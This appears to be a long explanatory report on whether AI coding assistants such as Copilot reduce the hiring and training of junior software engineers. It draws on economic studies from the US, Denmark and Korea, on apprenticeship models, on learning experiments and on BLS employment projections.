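Large companies that adopted the coding assistant GitHub Copilot probably hired fewer junior software engineers because of it. Their hiring of experienced engineers did not clearly fall, and they did not lose more staff than other companies. The best evidence comes from Raymond and Dillon's *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), which separates the effect of the tool from differences between the companies that buy it and those that don't. Studies of other employers have found different results, from a fall in junior jobs across many American industries to no measurable effect in Denmark.

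### Why adopters are hard to compare with other companies

Lindsey Raymond of MIT and Eleanor Dillon of Microsoft Research matched records of when each of 5,414 companies first bought Copilot to hiring data from Revelio Labs, which compiles LinkedIn profiles. They first made a simple comparison between companies that bought Copilot by June 2025 and companies that didn't. After ChatGPT's release, technical hiring at the adopters fell about 10 per cent relative to the others, but their technical headcount rose about 7 per cent. Someone could therefore conclude that AI either destroys or creates technical jobs, depending on which measure they used.

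Neither figure measures the effect of Copilot, because the two groups already differed before the company version went on sale in January 2023.

| Before Copilot | Later adopted it | Did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 10,754 | 4,218 |
| Monthly hires per 100 employees | 2.80 | 2.15 |
| Growth in employees, 2021 to 2022 | 10.5% | 5.4% |
| Junior share of employees | 57.7% | 62.8% |

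The companies that adopted the tool had hired unusually fast in 2021, so their hiring had further to fall, and most of the people they hired stayed. Technical hiring across the sample began to drop in March 2022, ten months before any of these companies could buy the tool. Hiring also slowed at companies that never bought it, from 2.7 per cent of their workforce a month in January 2022 to 1.8 per cent in December 2024.

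### The contract reviews

All 5,414 companies already paid GitHub to store and manage their code. About once a year, each company's purchasing staff met GitHub's sales team to review the contract. Large companies rarely let developers install new software without approval from lawyers, security staff and finance managers. Those people are already involved in the review, so it is a convenient time to buy something new. Even before Copilot existed, the share of companies buying extra GitHub licences rose from about 10 to 40 per cent in the two months around a review.

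Raymond and Dillon used the review dates on file in December 2022, the month before Copilot's launch. The dates mostly depended on when a company had first signed up with GitHub, often years earlier, so they had little to do with its hiring plans for 2023. A company with a review in February had a convenient chance to buy Copilot nine months before one with a review in November. The economists could therefore compare companies that had reached their review with companies that were still waiting.

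A year after their reviews, companies were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than they would have been without a review. In a typical month before their reviews, about 4 per cent of companies without the tool bought it, and the rate jumped in the month of the review.

The review dates weren't perfectly random. Larger companies had earlier reviews because GitHub's sales staff had tended to sign their biggest customers early in the year. Allowing for different hiring trends by company size and industry barely changed the results. Raymond and Dillon also checked whether companies reset their hiring budgets around the time of the review. When they repeated the analysis with each company's review date a year earlier, before Copilot was on sale, they found no effect on technical hiring. Companies also didn't hire fewer accountants after the later reviews, as they would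 have in a general hiring freeze.

### From 7.6 per cent to 29 per cent

Hiring of technical workers, including software, data, quality-assurance, infrastructure and security engineers, began to fall about five months after a review. By the twelfth month, reviewed companies were hiring 7.6 per cent fewer technical workers than they would have without the review (95 per cent confidence interval: about 0.4 to 14 per cent).

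The 7.6 per cent understates what Copilot did, because it is an average over all reviewed companies, and the review changed the decision of only about one in five. The rest would have bought the tool anyway by then, or still hadn't bought it. If the review affected hiring only by getting companies to adopt Copilot, that fifth must account for the whole fall, and their own fall must be about five times the average:

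effect of adopting Copilot = effect of the review ÷ increase in adoption

The calculation uses logarithms, so the results must be converted into percentages. With the monthly figures, −0.079 ÷ 0.193 is −0.41, or 34 per cent fewer hires. The headline figure of 29 per cent comes from quarterly data, in which the review lowered the logarithm of hiring by 0.073 and raised adoption by 21.5 percentage points. Dividing −0.073 by 0.215 gives −0.340, and e^(−0.340) is 0.71, or 29 per cent fewer hires. The average company hired about 55 technical workers a quarter before Copilot. A 29 per cent fall takes that to 39, while the average across all reviewed companies is 51.

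Dividing by a number as small as 0.215 also magnifies the uncertainty. The confidence interval for the 29 per cent estimate runs from 61 per cent fewer hires to 9 per cent more. The monthly estimate of 7.6 per cent is therefore better evidence that hiring fell. The 29 per cent is a best guess at how far it fell among companies that adopted Copilot because of the review. Companies that rushed to buy it, or never wanted it, might have responded differently.

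Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in departures. They estimated a 2.9 per cent increase, which is not statistically significant, and could rule out a rise of more than about 12 per cent. Technical headcount was 1.6 per cent lower after a year, also not significant. The hiring figures also imply only a small drop in headcount. The average company had 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 a month, so a 7.6 per cent cut in hiring means about 16 fewer recruits over a year, or 2 per cent of the technical staff. A company can therefore turn away many applicants while its existing engineers notice little difference.

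The vacancy data are consistent with this. Reviewed companies had about 14 per cent fewer technical vacancies open a year later, though this estimate is only weakly significant. They took no longer to fill their vacancies, so they seem to have wanted fewer people rather than struggled to find candidates who could work with AI.

### Fewer junior coders, and more qualified seniors

To see which jobs were affected, Raymond and Dillon had an AI model read LinkedIn job descriptions from before Copilot and estimate how much of each role was coding. The estimate was highest for software engineers, at 47 per cent, followed by application developers (36), data engineers (33) and quality-assurance engineers (22). It was lower for engineers working on infrastructure (19), cybersecurity (15), systems (7) and hardware or product design (5).

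Hiring fell among junior workers in the roles with the most coding. It did not fall more in those roles overall, or among junior workers overall. The estimates for junior hiring were negative in all four of the most coding-heavy roles and positive in the other four, and there was no such pattern for experienced workers. Adopting Copilot cut the share of junior technical recruits who entered the coding-heavy roles from 72 to 52 per cent.

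Hiring fell most for junior software engineers. Reviewed companies hired about 10 per cent fewer of them, which implies a fall of about 40 per cent at companies that adopted because of the review. The interval for that second estimate runs from a 72 per cent fall to a 1 per cent rise. The interval for experienced software engineers is even wider, from a 56 per cent fall to a 64 per cent rise, so the lack of a clear effect on them is only weak evidence that their hiring didn't change.

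"Junior" is also broader here than in most job advertisements, covering the lowest two of Revelio's seven seniority levels, which include interns, trainees and early-career staff. Junior software engineers had earned their bachelor's degrees 4.8 years earlier on average. The 40 per cent fall therefore covers both new graduates and people several years into their careers, and the fall for new graduates alone could be larger or smaller.

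Companies also became choosier about experienced engineers. At reviewed companies, newly hired experienced software engineers had about 1.3 more years since their degree, and the share with a master's or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. External hires into these jobs fell about 13 per cent, while the number filled internally did not clearly change. A student who gets a first job elsewhere and hopes to move to a large company later may find that harder too. The qualifications of newly hired juniors did not change.

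In trials of coding assistants, less experienced developers gained the most, so it seems odd that companies would want fewer of them. Raymond and Dillon explain it with a formula for the number of workers a company needs in a given job:

workers needed = total software work × share of the work given to that job ÷ output per worker

Suppose Copilot makes every engineer 25 per cent more productive and the company takes on 10 per cent more software work. Seniors' share of the work rises from half to 60 per cent because they finish small tasks with Copilot instead of passing them to juniors. The company then needs 30 per cent fewer juniors (1.1 × 0.8 ÷ 1.25 = 0.70) and 6 per cent more seniors (1.1 × 1.2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.06), even though productivity rose equally for both. These numbers are invented, and the economists couldn't observe how companies divided the work. But more software work overall would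 raise demand for both juniors and seniors, so it can't explain why their hiring diverged.

Companies that adopted Copilot do not appear to have made up for the fall in hiring by hiring more people offshore. More than half of the companies had technical staff in India, and the estimates suggest that, if anything, hiring fell slightly more there than at home. The estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference, but they don't support Indian students' hope that AI will lead companies to send more work to India.

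### How much of the hiring slump Copilot explains

Between 2022 and 2024, average technical hiring in the sample fell from 55.3 to 39.2 people a quarter. This fall also happens to be 29 per cent, but it covers all the companies, only about half of which had Copilot by 2024. Raymond and Dillon made three calculations to work out how much of the drop of 16.1 hires a quarter was due to Copilot.

| Assumption | Lost hires due to Copilot, per company per quarter | Share of the fall |
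|---|---|---|
| The average effect of a review applies to every company | 1.7 | 10% |
| Only adopters whose decision the review changed cut hiring | About 3 | 19% |
| Every adopter cut hiring as much as those companies did | 8.1 | 51% |

Market-wide causes therefore explain at least about half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022. The likely ones are higher interest rates, the correction after the hiring spree and the American tax change on software costs. The calculations are rough. Companies that bought Copilot eagerly might have cut hiring by more than I assumed in the third row, and the remainder could include effects of AI that don't depend on buying Copilot, such as managers delaying recruitment because they expect better tools.

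### How far the result applies

The companies in the sample employ 38 per cent of America's programmers, but they are large and old, averaging 8,284 employees and 47 years in business. Raymond and Dillon did not study small companies that previously couldn't afford to build their own software, which might use Copilot to start a project and hire their first engineer.

The hiring data end in June 2025, before business versions of coding agents such as Claude Code arrived. Agents can do much more of a junior developer's work than Copilot could then, so the effect on hiring may have grown since. It could also have shrunk if managers cut recruitment because they expected more from Copilot than it delivered. Either way, the 40 per cent figure is a poor forecast for someone graduating in 2030.

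The estimates also apply to individual companies, not the whole job market. Graduates whom adopting companies turn away may find work at smaller employers, which would reduce the total loss of junior jobs. But companies that use AI well may take customers from rivals, which would then hire fewer people too.

Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. It's not obvious which result Microsoft would prefer, since evidence that Copilot saves labour could help sell it, but evidence that it shuts out young people could embarrass the company. The greater concern is that the analysis depends on GitHub's internal sales records, so outside researchers can't easily repeat it.

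### Adopters across the American economy

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, also used Revelio's data to look for this pattern, but in a much wider group of 281,111 American firms and across all kinds of jobs. They had no sales records, so they counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to bring generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so.

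Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters was about 9 per cent lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment at the adopters kept rising along its earlier trend. The decline in junior employment came from slower hiring, as it did in the ADP payroll data and at the Copilot companies. Junior staff at adopting firms became slightly less likely to leave than those elsewhere. The fall was largest for juniors from mid-ranking universities and smaller for those from the most and least prestigious ones.

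The adopters account for about 16 per cent of the jobs in the data, and a smaller share of their staff is junior. If the 9 per cent fall applied evenly to all of them, it would equal roughly 1 per cent of junior jobs in the whole sample. Adoption at these firms would therefore have had little effect on the average young worker by 2025, although beginners set on working at one of them would have been affected more.

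Junior employment at the adopters began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, before most of them had advertised for an AI specialist, so adoption may not have caused the decline. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers cut recruitment early because they expected AI to take over junior tasks. If managers overestimated how soon that would happen, some of the jobs could return. But more than half of the adopters were in information or professional services, and something else might have affected those firms in early 2023.

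The economists therefore also measured time at each firm from the date of its first advertisement. Junior employment showed no unusual trend in the two years before that date, began to fall about six months after it, and was 8 per cent lower after two years. That makes AI a more plausible cause. They also found no sign that juniors at adopting firms were more sensitive to changes in interest rates. But these firms chose when to adopt, whereas the timing at the companies Raymond and Dillon studied depended partly on GitHub's contract calendar. Using advertisements to identify adopters also leaves out firms whose staff use AI without a specialist. If AI reduces hiring at those firms too, the true effect is larger than the estimate.

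### No effect in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that AI chatbots such as ChatGPT had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations, including software development, customer support, accounting and teaching. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to official records of each person's earnings and hours up to December 2024.

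Chatbot users' earnings and hours changed no differently from those of similar non-users, and the data rule out average effects of more than 2 per cent. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day, and there was no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations studied. Workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots did not change their hiring, separations or total employment, even among early-career workers. Among users, 85 per cent said they spent the time AI saved on other work tasks.

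Young workers in Denmark lost ground in the occupations most exposed to AI, as they did in the United States. In Sweden, according to research that Hosseini and Lichtinger cite, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs also fell, by about 5.5 per cent relative to less exposed jobs at the same employers. But in Denmark the decline was no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. This is a reason to suspect that something besides AI is hurting beginners, or that managers are cutting recruitment because of what they expect AI to do, whether or not they have adopted it.

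The Danish comparison also separated AI use from non-use less clearly than the Copilot comparison did. About 40 per cent of workers had used a chatbot at work even where employers neither encouraged nor provided them, compared with 93 per cent at workplaces that offered encouragement, a company chatbot and training. If AI reduces hiring, it could have done so to some extent in both groups. American companies, by contrast, usually block software they haven't approved, so those without Copilot had less AI help with their code.

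A change as narrow as the one Raymond and Dillon found could also be too small to show up in Denmark's total-employment figures. Sixteen fewer technical hires a quarter is only about 0.2 per cent of the workforce at a company with 8,000 employees. But that doesn't fully explain why the two studies differ, because Humlum and Vestergaard also looked at hiring and at early-career workers. The tools may explain some of the remaining difference, since Copilot was built for programming and software developers were only one of the occupations in the Danish study.

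### What a finding of no effect can rule out

Several American researchers have compared employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI and found no clear difference. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, calculated how large an effect such studies could have missed.

Between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers spent 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of their working hours using generative AI, and estimated in surveys that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 per cent. That is about 0.36 hours saved for each hour of use. In the harshest case, employers would cut an hour of employment for every hour saved, so each hour of AI use would eliminate about 0.36 hours of work.

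Meng and Chen re-ran two of the comparisons using the government's monthly household survey. In the first, the largest employment loss consistent with the data was 0.39, slightly more than the 0.36 expected if employers had turned all the time saved by AI into lost jobs. In the second, the figures were 0.45 and 0.35. Neither comparison found a clear fall in employment, but neither could rule out that worst case. AI was saving so little time that even the worst case would have been hard to detect in a survey of that size.

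This doesn't show that any jobs were lost, since the data are also consistent with no loss. The calculation assumes that employment in every occupation responds to AI in the same way and that AI use is proportional to exposure. Meng and Chen also made some methodological choices after seeing the results. They couldn't put the Danish findings or the payroll study on the same scale, because those measure different outcomes in different groups. The Danish records are more precise than a household survey, so the lack of an effect in them is harder to dismiss.

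Some of the other disagreements arise because researchers measure different things. Meng and Chen cite a study by Baird and colleagues that found a positive association between Copilot adoption and entry-level hiring. Raymond and Dillon's early comparisons show how this association could appear even if the tool reduces hiring, because growing companies are more likely to buy it. Studies that compare occupations can make AI look worse for hiring than it is, because programming ranks high on AI exposure and was also hit by the wider technology slump.

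Counting jobs also misses changes in the work itself, such as the rewritten tasks that Wang and colleagues found in job advertisements. Hosseini and Lichtinger linked some of this rewriting to AI adoption. After ChatGPT's release, firms that adopted AI removed more of the tasks it could do from their junior advertisements than other firms did, but their senior advertisements showed no such change. In Denmark, about 17 per cent of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, including checking AI's output, compared with 8 per cent of users at other workplaces. A beginner may therefore spend less of the week writing code than someone with the same job title did five years ago.

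## How will beginners gain experience if AI does the junior work?

Beginners will probably find it harder to gain experience than earlier generations did, and will have to get more of it outside paid work. Junior engineers used to learn by fixing small faults and writing routine features, which companies paid for because someone had to do it. Agents can now do much of that work, so each company has less reason to hire beginners, even though it will still need experienced engineers in ten years. In economists' models, the career ladder can survive or collapse, depending mainly on how much more a trained engineer can do with AI than AI can do alone. Experiments suggest that people learn less when AI writes the code for them, though perhaps not when they ask it for explanations.

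### Who pays for training

The economist Gary Becker argued that companies spend too little on teaching general skills because rivals can hire the trained workers. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano explains that juniors used to produce useful work while they learned, so companies recovered their costs before the juniors could leave. An American law firm, for example, could bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews.

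In a made-up example, a new software engineer costs a company $120,000 in the first year, counting pay and the time seniors spend teaching. If the engineer's bug fixes and small features are worth $110,000, the training costs the company only $10,000. If an agent can do the same work for $10,000, the engineer's work is worth only that much to the company, and the training costs $110,000. The company gets the money back only if the engineer stays for years at less than the market rate, and a rival that trained nobody can offer the full rate. Each company therefore saves money by leaving the training to others, but if they all do so, there will be fewer experienced engineers to hire.

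### When training still pays

Garicano and Luis Rayo worked out when an employer would still take on a beginner. They built on their model of apprenticeship in *Relational knowledge transfers* (2017), in which the apprentice has no money to pay for training and can leave at any time. The employer therefore teaches a little at a time, and the apprentice keeps working for low pay because there is more to learn.

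A simplified version shows the arithmetic. The apprentice works unpaid, and r is the rate at which both sides discount future income. To keep the apprentice from leaving, the employer has to teach enough to raise the apprentice's output by a fraction r each year. If training starts at an output of S a year and ends at the full output H, then:

length of training = ln(H ÷ S) ÷ r

employer's profit in today's money = S × ln(H ÷ S) ÷ r

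If an apprentice starts at a lower level of output, the training lasts longer but the apprentice produces less during it. The employer's profit is highest when the starting level is about 37 per cent (1/e) of full output. The employer therefore teaches the apprentice up to that level for free, and the apprentice then works in exchange for further teaching.

AI changes apprenticeships in two ways. Apprentices who know less than AI add nothing, so their useful work has to start above AI's level. A fully trained engineer may also produce more with AI than before. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) compare the output of a fully trained worker with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable for the employer as it was before AI. If it is below e, training gets shorter, and further advances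 in AI can end it altogether.

The table uses the simplified formulas and a discount rate of 20 per cent a year. A fully trained engineer without AI produces 100 units a year.

| Situation | Novice just better than AI | Fully trained engineer | Ratio | Length of training | Employer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | – | 100 | – | 5.0 years | 184 |
| AI raises the floor | 60 | 100 | 1.7 | 2.6 years | 153 |
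| AI raises the floor further | 80 | 100 | 1.25 | 1.1 years | 89 |
| AI raises floor and ceiling | 60 | 200 | 3.3 | 5.0 years | 368 |

If recruiting and onboarding a beginner costs the equivalent of 100 units, the employer stops hiring in the third case. Real junior developers are also well paid, which reduces the profit and would make employers stop hiring sooner.

In *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (Kellogg Insight, 2026), Rayo calls the outcome "a race between the two". A company could estimate the ratio of what a highly trained person produces with AI to what AI produces alone, but nobody seems to have published one for software. The ratio could also change quickly. Agents that need less supervision increase what AI can produce alone, while agents that let one engineer run several projects increase what that engineer can produce with AI.

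### How a profession could lose its expertise

Garicano and Rayo study one employer and one apprentice. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models what happens over generations. In the model, each expert needs N routine tasks done and can give them to novices or machines. Novices learn from the experts they work for and become experts in the next period. They accept low wages in return for learning, but their wages can't fall below zero.

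Besides N, the outcome depends on a machine's cost per task (ρ), how quickly supervision becomes more expensive as an expert gives novices more tasks (c), and how much novices can work out for themselves (ν).

| Long-run result | Cost of machines | Starting stock of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise dies out | ρ at or below c(1 − ν) | Any |
| Expertise dies out | ρ above c(1 − ν) | Below a critical level |
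| Expertise grows slowly | ρ between c(1 − ν) and cN | Above the critical level |
| Expertise grows at full speed | ρ at or above cN | Above the critical level |

In one of Ide's examples (N = 3, c = 1, ν = 0), expertise dies out if machines cost less than 1 per task. At a cost of 1.2, the result depends on the starting point. With an initial stock of expertise of 2.09, novices end up doing 1.2 of every 3 tasks and expertise grows. With a stock of 1.99, expertise collapses because the experts know slightly too little for novices to accept very low pay. The experts therefore use more machines, the next generation learns less, and its novices have even less reason to accept low pay.

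In Ide's model, employers automate too much entry-level work because they can't collect the full value of what they teach novices. When expertise is growing, novices would eventually be willing to pay to do the automated tasks themselves, but they have no money. Ide estimates that automating 30 per cent of entry-level tasks would lower annual growth in US output per person by 0.35 percentage points. He calls this an illustration, not a forecast, and it leaves out any new ideas that AI produces.

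In the model, every entry-level task teaches the same amount, so the model overstates the harm if agents mostly take over tedious work that taught juniors little. In its basic version, machines also can't replace experts. If agents eventually do senior engineers' work too, companies won't suffer from having trained too few seniors, but that wouldn't help people hoping to become senior engineers.

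Training could fail even if juniors were able to pay for it by accepting lower wages. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, model an industry of many small firms, none of which noticeably affects how much the industry's workers learn. If on-the-job learning matters enough, the same economy can settle into a state of either high or low learning. Cheaper AI helps workers in the high-learning state, because skilled managers use it to create new tasks for beginners, but pushes learning towards zero in the low-learning state. Firms earn roughly the same profits in both, so they have little reason to move to the better one. Afrouzi and colleagues recommend taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidising the creation of new ones. A tax on all AI could backfire because it would discourage the creation of new tasks as well as automation.

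### Interviews in South Korea

Software engineers in South Korea describe something close to these models. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (Yu and Moon, 2026) is based on interviews with 14 people in March 2026. Eight were students or recent graduates who had not yet started their careers, and six were engineers with at least six years' experience, at companies from start-ups to large enterprises.

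The senior engineers said that they now used AI for work they would once have given to juniors. One start-up founder had let many junior engineers go in late 2025 and noticed no effect on productivity. He could think of nothing a junior did better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won a month, though he had learned the trade himself by doing such work as a part-time developer. An engineer at a large company disagreed, saying that juniors there still did and learned much the same things, but now with AI. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes may protect juniors at large companies, though one interview can't establish that.

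All eight younger participants said they could now get good results at university without the struggle they remembered. One had taken two similar courses and received the same grade in both, but felt he had learned much more in the one where he hadn't relied on ChatGPT. He had tried to do his assignments himself until nearly everyone else was getting almost perfect marks with AI. The senior engineers still expected recruits to have hands-on experience. One said that generating code now took little effort but checking it still took a lot, and people learn to check code from their own mistakes.

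Yu and Moon recruited the participants through their own contacts, and 14 interviews can't show how common these experiences are. They also didn't follow anyone over time, so the study records fears that the next generation of seniors will be less able but doesn't test whether those fears are justified.

The Korean job market gives those fears some basis. Advertisements for IT jobs fell 43 per cent between 2023 and 2024, and only 4.4 per cent were for entry-level positions, according to press figures that Yu and Moon cite. Large technology companies have mostly stopped recruiting graduates in yearly cohorts. The Bank of Korea has found that AI use at work is almost twice as common in Korea as in the United States. But Korean employers find it hard to dismiss staff, so they tend to cut recruitment in any downturn, and Yu and Moon accept that AI's share of the decline is uncertain.

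### Do people learn less when AI helps them program?

The most informative trial comes from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent and had little to gain from the result. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) paid 52 Python programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library none of them had used that helps programs do several things at once. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI chat assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

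The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because the group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but all of its members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

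| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
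| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent, close to the 67 per cent that divyavanmahajan's *AI Coding Assistants May Hinder Skill Development* (2026) reports for the group without AI. AI may therefore do little harm to people who make an effort to understand the answer. But the groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use AI, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able.

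The trial is only indirect evidence about beginners. More than half of the participants had programmed for at least seven years, and just four had three years' experience or less. They received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as possible. They took the quiz straight afterwards, so the trial doesn't measure what they would have remembered a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than their chat assistant, because an agent's user has to think less about what to ask.

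Studies of students have found similar results. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that students with coding agents could finish tasks without understanding the code. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment with an introductory assignment, students with AI performed better but retained less. *Patterns of Learner–AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course* (2026) found no measurable gain in learning among students at the University of Tartu in Estonia, even though they used AI more for explanations and fixing errors than for writing code. The research varies in quality. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) rates many of the programming studies it covers as having a high risk of bias, and some of them allowed AI in the final exam.

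AI can also teach. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which medical students revised orthopaedics for a week with either ChatGPT or ordinary internet resources. Those with ChatGPT scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on an exam without AI, enough to move an average student to about the 66th percentile. In another trial in the paper, AI made no difference to exam results, and students with AI attempted fewer practice questions. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), a semester-long trial in a compulsory first course, found that a short lesson can improve how programming students use AI. An AI tutor can therefore help a motivated student learn a textbook subject, but none of these trials tested whether it can replace several years of work on a real system.

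### Employers that are hiring more juniors

In February 2026 IBM announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for software developers. Nickle LaMoreaux, its head of human resources, said on IBM's website that without such hires "there's no pipeline; the well simply dries up" in three to five years. She acknowledged that AI could do most of the entry-level jobs that existed two or three years earlier. IBM had therefore rewritten those jobs, and its junior developers now spend less time on routine coding.

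IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring but would not say how many people that meant, according to PYMNTS's *IBM to Triple Entry-Level Hiring as AI Rewrites Junior Roles*. If the starting number is small, tripling it might not create many jobs. IBM repeated the plan in June while promoting free student access to Bob, its AI tool, Fortune (2026) reported. The plan shows that a large employer can see a business reason to train beginners, but it doesn't show how many people IBM hired.

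Other employers expect AI to reduce their hiring of beginners. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) surveyed managers, most of them probably chief executives or board members, at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy. On average, the managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, and more for beginners than for experienced staff.

### Different first jobs

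In the same survey, Rost and Stephany asked managers to imagine that they needed extra capacity for a long time, and randomly described the work as either standardised or requiring judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers given the second description were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. These are stated intentions, not hiring decisions, but they suggest that juniors would be safer if companies gave them harder work from the start.

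A beginner on a software team might interview a hospital's receptionists, turn their answers into instructions for an AI agent, and check the results. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) sketches a similar career path for call centres, in which new staff move from handling calls to evaluating AI conversations and then designing them. It leaves open whether firms would pay for this redesign or simply hire fewer people.

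Checking code requires the judgement that juniors used to gain by writing it. Employers seem to be responding by asking for that judgement in advance. In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) found from American vacancies that employers asked for more experience under the same software job titles after ChatGPT's release. The remaining junior vacancies put more emphasis on problem solving, communication and attention to detail, but not on specialist AI skills. Better-designed junior jobs therefore won't help beginners much if companies fill them with people who already have two or three years' experience.

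One of the Korean engineers described how her team trains newcomers with no experience. A newcomer first makes a tiny correction, such as adding a missing full stop, and takes it through review and release. The tasks then grow until the newcomer has to find a problem and solve it without instructions. An agent could add the full stop in seconds, but the team gives newcomers the task for practice.

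Airlines and nuclear plants pay for their staff to practice skills that automation has made unnecessary in daily work. American regulators urge airlines to let pilots fly by hand, and they require nuclear operators to train regularly in simulators. Most software engineers have no equivalent regulator, so their practice depends on what each employer is willing to pay for.

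## Are other technology jobs safer than programming?

A few are, but they employ far fewer people than software development, and employers in several of the fastest-growing ones look for experience or a master's degree. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects the number of data scientists to grow by about a third between 2025 and 2035 and the number of security analysts by a fifth, compared with a tenth for software developers. It expects IT support to shrink. BLS assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. Its forecasts cover workers of every age, so an occupation can grow while its beginners struggle.

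### The official outlook to 2035

The table uses the latest of BLS's annual ten-year projections, *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, along with BLS profiles such as *Information Security Analysts* and *Web Developers and Digital Designers*. A year in brackets marks a figure from an earlier edition. The two approximate job counts are calculated from the growth figures.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected change, 2025–35 | Median pay, May 2025 | Usual entry requirement |
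|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | About 276,000 | +34.6% | $120,230 | Bachelor's degree |
| Computer research scientist | About 40,000 (2024) | +21.8% | $140,300 | Master's degree |
| Information security analyst | 192,900 | +21% | $129,180 | Bachelor's degree and earlier IT work |
| Computer network architect | 180,200 (2022) | +13% (2023–33) | $134,050 | Bachelor's degree |
| Computer systems analyst | 531,400 (2022) | +11% (2023–33) | $105,850 | Bachelor's degree |
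| Software developer | 1,717,800 | +10% | $135,980 | Bachelor's degree |
| Computer hardware engineer | 84,100 (2023) | +7% (2023–33) | $161,740 | Bachelor's degree |
| Software tester | 187,600 | +6% | $104,300 | Bachelor's degree |
| Web and digital interface designer | 132,700 | +6% | $104,000 | High school diploma to bachelor's degree |
| Web developer | 87,400 | +4% | $92,650 | High school diploma to bachelor's degree |
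| Network and systems administrator | 339,900 (2022) | −3% (2023–33) | $99,130 | Bachelor's degree |
| Computer support specialist | 882,300 (2024) | −3% (2024–34) | $62,890 | Some college, or certificates |
| Computer programmer | 121,200 (2024) | −6% (2024–34) | $100,390 | Bachelor's degree |

Growth rates overstate the importance of small occupations. BLS expects 174,700 more software developers by 2035, 40,600 more security analysts and, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *The 10 fastest-growing jobs in America over the next decade*, 95,400 more data scientists. Software development would add more jobs than the other six occupations with 2025–35 figures combined.

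The News International's *High-paying jobs booming despite heavy AI exposure* (2026) describes the 174,700 as job openings, but it is the net increase in jobs over ten years. BLS expects about 106,100 openings a year for developers and testers together, and only about 18,500 of those would be new jobs. The rest depend on employers replacing people who leave, and a company that gives a departing junior's tasks to an AI agent may not hire a replacement.

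A shrinking occupation can have more vacancies than a growing one because employers replace people who leave. BLS expected about 50,500 openings a year for support specialists between 2024 and 2034, all to replace people leaving the occupation, compared with about 14,100 a year in security, which is growing.

### Four editions of the forecast

BLS has cut its ten-year outlook for software developers in every edition since the one for 2022 to 2032. The table shows four editions, and its last column gives the change in employment since 2022, comparing the job counts in the oldest edition with the most recent ones.

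| Occupation | 2022–32 | 2023–33 | 2024–34 | 2025–35 | Actual change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | +35.2% | – | +33.5% | +34.6% | +63% |
| Information security analysts | +31.5% | +32.7% | +28.5% | +21% | +14% |
| Software developers | +25.7% | +17.9% | +15.8% | +10% | +8% |
| Software testers | +20.3% | +11.8% | – | +6% | −7% |
| Web developers | +17.0% | +9.0% | – | +4% | −12% |
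| Computer support specialists | +5.4% | – | −3% | – | −3% (to 2024) |
| Computer programmers | −11.2% | −9.6% | −6% | – | −18% (to 2024) |
| All occupations | +2.8% | +4.0% | +3.1% | +3.5% | +4% |

The outlook for the whole economy barely changed, so the cuts are specific to software. A later starting point doesn't fully explain them either. BLS expected 2.0 million developers by 2032 in the oldest edition, and it now expects 1.89 million by 2035.

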